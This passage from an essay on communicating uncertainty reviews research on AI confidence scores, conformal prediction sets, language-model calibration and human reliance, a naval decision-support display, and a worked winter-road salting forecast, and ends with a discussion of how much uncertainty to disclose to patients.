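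*A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that the guarantee may encourage inexperienced clinicians to rely on too few past cases. The guarantee holds on average however few cases there are, but any one hospital may be unlucky in the cases it uses. With 19 past cases, the cut-off for a 95 per cent list is the lowest of their 19 scores. The chance that the resulting lists contain the right answer less than 90 per cent of the time is then

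0.9¹⁹ = 0.14

or about one in seven. With 999 past cases, this would almost never happen.

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) concludes that researchers still poorly understand how people use prediction sets. It also says that research on the method prioritises the guaranteed rate over other things that matter to decision-makers, such as the losses from a wrong decision. The highways manager might get the list "freeze or no freeze" whether the chance of a freeze was 10 or 30 per cent, but should salt the road only if it was 30.

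### Do these signals improve decisions?

Poorly calibrated confidence scores can do harm. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), people who worked with an underconfident system rejected more of its good advice, and its help improved their accuracy less.

People can learn to correct for misstated confidence if they get feedback. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants judged whether an AI system's answer was right from its confidence score alone, then immediately learned whether it was. They improved with practice when the system was overconfident or underconfident, and even when higher scores meant lower accuracy. Emergency doctors, who seldom hear what happened to patients they sent home, would have much less chance to learn this.

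Calibrated confidence scores may not be enough to improve people's decisions. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) cites earlier research in which showing a model's confidence helped people judge when to trust it, but did not by itself improve the decisions they made with it. In the paper's own experiment, adding a correction based on prospect theory, which describes how people distort probabilities, improved decisions. But if the correction changes the numbers people see, those numbers may no longer match how often the model is right.

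How people respond also depends on where the uncertainty appears. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Half the answers were wrong, and participants could search the web to check them. One group saw no indication of uncertainty. The others saw it as a score for the whole answer, as scores for each step of the reasoning, or as highlights on words the model had been less sure of.

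| What people saw | Effect compared with no uncertainty |
|---|---|
| Score for the whole answer | Less confidence in their own answers |
| Scores for reasoning steps | Less confidence in their own answers, and less checking of outside sources |
| Highlighted words | More agreement with the model |

None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. Highlighting a few words may have made the rest of the answer seem trustworthy. The highlights were based on how likely the model had been to choose each word, and that likelihood can be high even when the statement is false.

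The researchers calculated and displayed uncertainty differently for each group, so the level of detail may not explain all the differences between the groups. They also deliberately kept scores that were too high for wrong answers, as they often are in practice. The experiment therefore tested typical scores, and well-calibrated ones might do better.

Explanations can also affect people's confidence more than their accuracy. In a difficult task in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people were right 37.0 per cent of the time on their own, 49.8 per cent after seeing an AI system's answer, and 48.8 per cent after also reading an explanation, even though their confidence rose. The published statistics imply that this study had only about 27 participants. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people followed AI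 predictions more often with a neutral explanation than with none.

A system's confidence can also change how confident people are in their own judgement. In *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), people whose self-confidence was less well calibrated made slightly less accurate decisions with an AI adviser, but this correlation (−.22) does not show that poor calibration caused the errors.

### What language models know and what users think they know

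A language model may produce useful information about its own reliability that its users never see. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured the probability that three models assigned to their own answers. The 301 participants in the main experiments read the answers and the models' explanations, but not these probabilities, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

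The table shows how well the models' probabilities and the participants' estimates distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Each figure is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would give .50.

| Model and type of question | Model's probabilities | Participants' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | .75 | .59 |
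| PaLM2, multiple choice | .75 | .60 |
| GPT-4o mini, short answer | .78 | .59 |

Participants also generally overestimated the models' accuracy. In a second set of experiments, the researchers varied the explanations' wording and length. Participants' estimates were lowest when a model wrote "I am not sure", higher when it wrote "I am somewhat sure", and highest when it wrote "I am sure". Longer explanations made participants more confident but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

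Steyvers and colleagues then tested the effect of matching the wording to the model's internal confidence, by selecting the ratings where the two happened to match rather than running a new experiment. In those ratings, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. In the sports studies, "I am not sure" had made human advisers look worse and was unrelated to the quality of their advice. Here it was useful because it marked the answers that were more likely to be wrong.

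But matching the wording did not help people answer the multiple-choice questions more accurately. Most participants knew too little about the subjects to improve on the models. They chose the model's answer 82 per cent of the time. When they chose another, they were right in 33 per cent of cases, while the model's answer was right in 39 per cent of those same cases. A warning might help more if people could look up the answer or ask an expert.

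These models are now old, and newer ones may express doubt differently. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews studies that found models used few hedging words, including a 2023 study in which the models' stated confidence averaged 94 per cent regardless of how good their explanations were. The effect of length may be harder to remove by improving the models, because it depends on how people read.

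### Trust, following and deciding well

Trusting advice, following it and deciding well are different things, though studies often treat them as the same. Trust is what people think of the advice or the adviser, while following advice means doing what it recommends. To judge whether people decide well, researchers also need to know when the advice was right.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) divides people's responses into four kinds: following right advice, following wrong advice, rejecting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. Suppose two doctors use a system that gives a yes-or-no diagnosis for 100 patients and is right about 80 of them. Both follow it 82 times:

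| | Doctor A | Doctor B |
|---|---|---|
| Follows right advice | 66 | 76 |
| Follows wrong advice | 16 | 6 |
| Rejects right advice | 14 | 4 |
| Rejects wrong advice | 4 | 14 |
| Correct decisions | 70 | 90 |

A study that recorded only how often Doctor A and Doctor B followed the advice would find no difference between them, but Doctor A does worse than the system alone and Doctor B does better. If there were more than two possible diagnoses, a doctor could reject wrong advice and still choose the wrong diagnosis.

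In trials reported in *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty*, people were less likely to say they would wear glasses as protection against COVID-19 when told how uncertain the benefit was. In Norway, adding the margin of error to a plain-language summary also made the information seem less trustworthy, while in the United States any such effect was too small to be reliable. The drop in willingness is not necessarily a bad result, since some people may have been right to decide against wearing glasses. But for someone who already owns a pair, wearing them is little trouble, so even a small chance of protection could make it worthwhile.

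## What should decision-support information contain?

Lipshitz and Strauss recommended that decision aids support sense-making (working out what is going on) and assumption-based reasoning as well as calculation. They did not build such an aid, but researchers working for the US Navy had recently built one on similar principles.

### A display that lists assumptions

In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after mistaking it for an attacker. The Navy responded with a research programme on decisions under stress. Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996), in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*, explain why threats are hard to identify. About twelve kinds of information can help officers judge an aircraft's intent, but two or three are rarely enough. For example, officers generally regard an aircraft above 20,000 feet as harmless and one below 10,000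 feet as a possible threat, but many aircraft fly in between.

*Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes the display that the programme developed. One panel lists the evidence for and against the current assessment of an aircraft, what is unknown, and what an officer must assume to accept the assessment. For instance, an officer who considers an aircraft hostile may be assuming that it is armed, and could send a friendly aircraft to check. Another panel shows the planned responses and the best time for each.

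Eight expert teams tried an earlier version of the display in a simulator, each working through two scenarios with it and two without. With the display, the teams identified more of the critical aircraft and ships in the early and middle stages of a scenario. They were also more likely to defend themselves in time against imminent threats, and they exchanged fewer messages to clarify the situation.

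Morrison and colleagues evaluated all the panels together, so their test cannot show whether listing assumptions helped. The officers spent more time on the panels that summarised what an aircraft was doing, but they said the list of evidence and assumptions helped substantially when the data conflicted and they had time to read it.

The naval course in questioning assumptions provides more specific evidence, although it changed how officers thought rather than what they saw on a screen. It also helps address the worry that listing reasons for doubt will destroy people's confidence. Cohen and colleagues measured how much more confident officers were in their preferred assessment than in the next best one. This gap was larger with training in both studies (by 12.5 and 20 per cent), though neither difference was statistically reliable. In an Army experiment, Cohen, Freeman and colleagues also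 found that such training did not reduce confidence (*Training Critical Thinking Skills for Battlefield Situation Assessment*).

Kern, Hüttenbrenner and colleagues (2026) say in *Decision-Making in Emergency Response Organisations* that emergency commanders still make little use of decision-support systems. They argue that many systems supply a lot of raw data and are designed for commanders who compare options systematically. In one of their examples, the 2013 fire at a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, firefighters tackled the blaze like an ordinary building fire, and several died when the ammonium nitrate stored there exploded. The paper is inconsistent about how much the crews knew about the chemical, but they did not realise how quickly the fire could make it explode. A short warning that the usual approach was safe only if nothing could explode might have helped them more than a long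 list of the depot's contents.

### What each strategy needs

People trying to reduce uncertainty need different information from people preparing for trouble. The table is based on how each strategy works.

| Strategy | What the person needs to know |
|---|---|
| Reduction | What they can still learn, when, and whether it could change the choice |
| Assumption-based reasoning | What the forecast or advice assumes, and what would show that the assumption has failed |
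| Weighing pros and cons | How likely each outcome is, and the action threshold |
| Forestalling | Which bad outcomes are worth preparing for, and the last moment to act |

Suppression needs no information, but a forecaster can make it harder by never giving a single number alone.

Anyone who tells people that more information is coming should also say whether it could change the decision. Otherwise people may wait for facts that should not affect their choices, as Bastardi and Shafir's participants did. Similarly, in *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty in Research Synthesis*, Kale, Kay and Hullman propose software that lets evidence reviewers try alternative analyses and see which analytic choices affect the result, so that they can tell which doubts matter.

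The forecaster can supply the probability of a freeze, but how high it must be to justify acting depends on the user's costs. Oral and colleagues reviewed visualisation tools designed for decisions and found a notable lack of tools that let users specify how much each consideration matters to them. A tool without this feature might show a 31 per cent chance of ice, but it could not show a particular user whether that was high enough to act on.

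Cohen and colleagues object to relying on probabilities alone, arguing that nobody can picture, or plan effectively for, an aircraft that is 70 per cent hostile and 30 per cent not. This is too strong for the winter road, where a standby crew is a good plan for a 30 per cent chance of ice. But the manager cannot work out from the probability what to watch for during the evening, so the forecast should also include its main assumption.

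### One forecast, rewritten

Suppose that at six in the evening the depot receives a forecast of one line: "Low tonight: 1 degree." The forecaster knows more than this. There is a 70 per cent chance that cloud will stay over the road all night, and the chance of a freeze is then only 10 per cent. If the sky clears, it is 80 per cent. The overall chance of a freeze is

0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 80% = 31%

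By ten o'clock the forecaster will know whether the cloud is staying, and the lorries can leave as late as ten and still finish before ice is likely. A fuller forecast could have six lines:

| Line of the forecast | What it is for | Support |
|---|---|---|
| The low will be about 1 degree, and very probably between −3 and 5. | Guarding against suppression | Experiments, though some readers misunderstand ranges |
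| The chance that the road will freeze is 31 per cent. | Weighing | Experiments |
| At your costs, salt if the chance is above 17 per cent. | Weighing | Experiments that combined advice with a probability |
| Cloud will probably keep the road warm. If the sky clears, the chance of a freeze rises to 80 per cent. | Assumption-based reasoning | Inferred, partly from the naval course |
| We will know at ten. If the cloud is staying, the chance falls to 10 per cent and you need not salt. | Reduction | Inferred from the value of information |
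| The lorries must leave by ten. If you have not heard from us by then, send them. | Forestalling | Inferred |

A manager who took the original forecast literally would leave the road unsalted, at an expected cost of 0.31 × 6,000 = 1,860. With the probability and the threshold, the manager would salt for 1,000. With the line about ten o'clock as well, the manager could wait and salt only if the sky clears, which costs

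0.7 × 600 + 0.3 × 1,000 = 720

on average, plus whatever it costs to keep the drivers until ten. Most of the saving therefore comes from lines that experiments support. The rest, up to 280 a night, comes from lines that rest on reasoning alone. None of the experiments tested all six lines together, and a busy duty officer might not read them all.

The forecaster could also say how confident they are, for instance if the road sensor has failed. In two experiments on night-time temperatures, *Uncertain About Uncertainty* found that people decided more cautiously when the forecasters were less sure. The second experiment also varied the spread of the forecast, and a wide spread had a larger effect than low confidence. So people can use both kinds of information, but more caution is not always better. If the forecaster has already widened the range because of the broken sensor, a separate warning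 could make readers count the same doubt twice.

### Should different people get different forecasts?

Percentages in a forecast might help people who are good with numbers but confuse everyone else. Grounds tested this in three salting experiments. The largest analysed the decisions of 695 American adults, who were recruited online and could earn a bonus for deciding well. Unlike LeClerc's experiment on combining probabilities with advice, it included a group who saw probabilities without advice on whether to salt. The table shows the average expected cost per night.

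| What people saw | All 695 | The 59 with no education beyond high school |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | $1,053 | $1,115 |
| Advice | $1,032 | $1,019 |
| Probability | $1,020 | $1,034 |
| Probability and advice | $1,012 | $1,030 |

Seeing a probability lowered costs by about $32 a night compared with seeing only the temperature. Adding advice to the probability saved only another $8, which could easily be due to chance. But the advice made people less likely to leave the road unsalted when the risk was just above the threshold. People with little education also benefited from seeing probabilities, though there were few of them in each group.

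More numerate people made better decisions with every kind of forecast, even when they saw only a temperature. Their advantage therefore cannot come only from understanding percentages. They may also be better at weighing the cost of salt against the penalty. Among the 237 people with the lowest numeracy scores, those who saw a probability did about $35 a night better than those who saw only a temperature. That gain was as large as the one for the whole sample, but in this smaller group it fell just short of statistical significance.

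Probabilities thus did not seem to harm less numerate people, but the analysis may have excluded those most at risk. Grounds first removed 27 participants who had not understood the forecasts and 106 who had made too many mistakes on a simple reading task. In an earlier online experiment without bonuses, probabilities did not improve decisions, perhaps because people had little reason to think about them.

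The forecasts in these experiments were also much shorter than the six lines above. Grounds cites a 2007 study by Ellen Peters and colleagues in which less numerate people understood more and chose better when they saw less information. Together, these findings suggest giving everyone a probability but keeping the rest short.

Other studies give little reason to tailor forecasts to education or profession. Grounds, Joslyn and Otsuka (2017), in *Probabilistic Interval Forecasts*, found that the benefit of a range with a stated probability did not depend on education. *Understanding clinical and non-clinical decisions under uncertainty* gave a salting task to 462 people. Medical students and doctors averaged $1,022 in costs, against $1,061 for people outside medicine. This shows that some groups decide better than others, but not that they need different forecasts. The groups also differed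 in age; the median was 20 for non-medical participants and 49 for senior doctors.

It makes more sense to tailor a forecast to the decision than to the user's tolerance of uncertainty. The highways manager and the builder with fresh concrete have different thresholds for acting, which a questionnaire on tolerance of uncertainty would not reveal.

Personal attitudes matter more when a patient dislikes unknown odds. Suppose a doctor's best estimate is that a treatment has a 50 per cent chance of working, but the true figure could be anywhere from 30 to 70. Because of its side effects, the treatment is worthwhile only if the chance is above 40 per cent. A patient who hears only "50 per cent" accepts it. Now suppose the patient hears the range as well, and reacts like the average participant in Tanaka and colleagues' experiment with partly hidden chips. The patient will then treat the chance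 as

0.5 − 0.61 × 0.4/2 = 0.38

and refuse. By leaving out the range, the doctor would steer the patient towards the option with the higher expected value, but would also hide something that matters to the patient. The doctor could instead give both figures and ask whether the patient would accept the treatment if the chance were known to be exactly 50 per cent. If the answer is yes, the patient can consider whether the missing knowledge is a good enough reason to refuse.

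### How much should people see?

One position is to show everyone the uncertainty by default. The World Meteorological Organization argues in its *Guidelines on communicating forecast uncertainty*, written for weather services, that doing so improves decisions, manages users' expectations and increases their confidence. Full disclosure also suits forecasts with many kinds of user, because the forecaster can't know everyone's costs.

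The main practical objection to giving more detail about uncertainty is that it can overload users. *Communicating uncertainty in seasonal and interannual climate forecasts in Europe* warns that users may ignore or misinterpret information they cannot follow. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes a focus group of readers with little technical knowledge. They saw a table that used plus and minus signs to show how each source of uncertainty might affect the result. The whole group found the table confusing and thought the signs cancelled each other out. More detail can also change behaviour without improving it, as Villavicencio and colleagues found with confidence scores for each step of a language model's reasoning.

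A second position is to show only the uncertainty that bears on the decision. This saves readers' time and may prevent pointless delay. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes an experiment by Tversky and Shafir in which students imagined being offered a holiday. Those who did not know whether they had passed an exam were much less likely to book than those who knew their result, and were willing to pay a small sum to postpone the decision.

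But someone then has to decide what is relevant, which brings back the problem of uncertainty absorption. "Salt tonight" is good advice for the highways manager but useless to the builder. If the forecaster has misjudged the manager's costs, the manager can't notice, because the advice leaves out the figures that would reveal the mistake. Selecting information is safer when the forecaster knows the decision well and the reader can still see the probability.

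A third possibility is to start with a short forecast and let people ask for more. Grounds mentions earlier experiments in which participants had to request uncertainty information, and they did. But people in an experiment may have little else to do, and people outside one may not know there is anything to ask for. Someone who mistakes a range for the day's high and low temperatures has no reason to ask what it means, and an emergency commander may not have time to ask.

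Anything that could change the choice should therefore come first. For the winter road, this means the 31 per cent chance of a freeze, the 17 per cent threshold, and the news due at ten that could make salting unnecessary. The depot also needs the departure time. The temperature range and cloud details can go on a second page.

Another reason for withholding information, especially in medicine, is to spare people distress. Some people at risk of Huntington's disease decline a genetic test, but they make that choice themselves. If a doctor or designer decides that patients could not bear to know, the patients lose both the choice and the chance to prepare. The decision may also rest on a poor guess, like the untested predictions Hullman's chart makers made about their readers.

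It is usually better to ask people first how much they want to know about uncertainty. A doctor can ask this before discussing a prognosis, and respect the answer. If some of the uncertainty could affect whether the patient should have an operation, the doctor can say so before the patient decides whether to hear the details.
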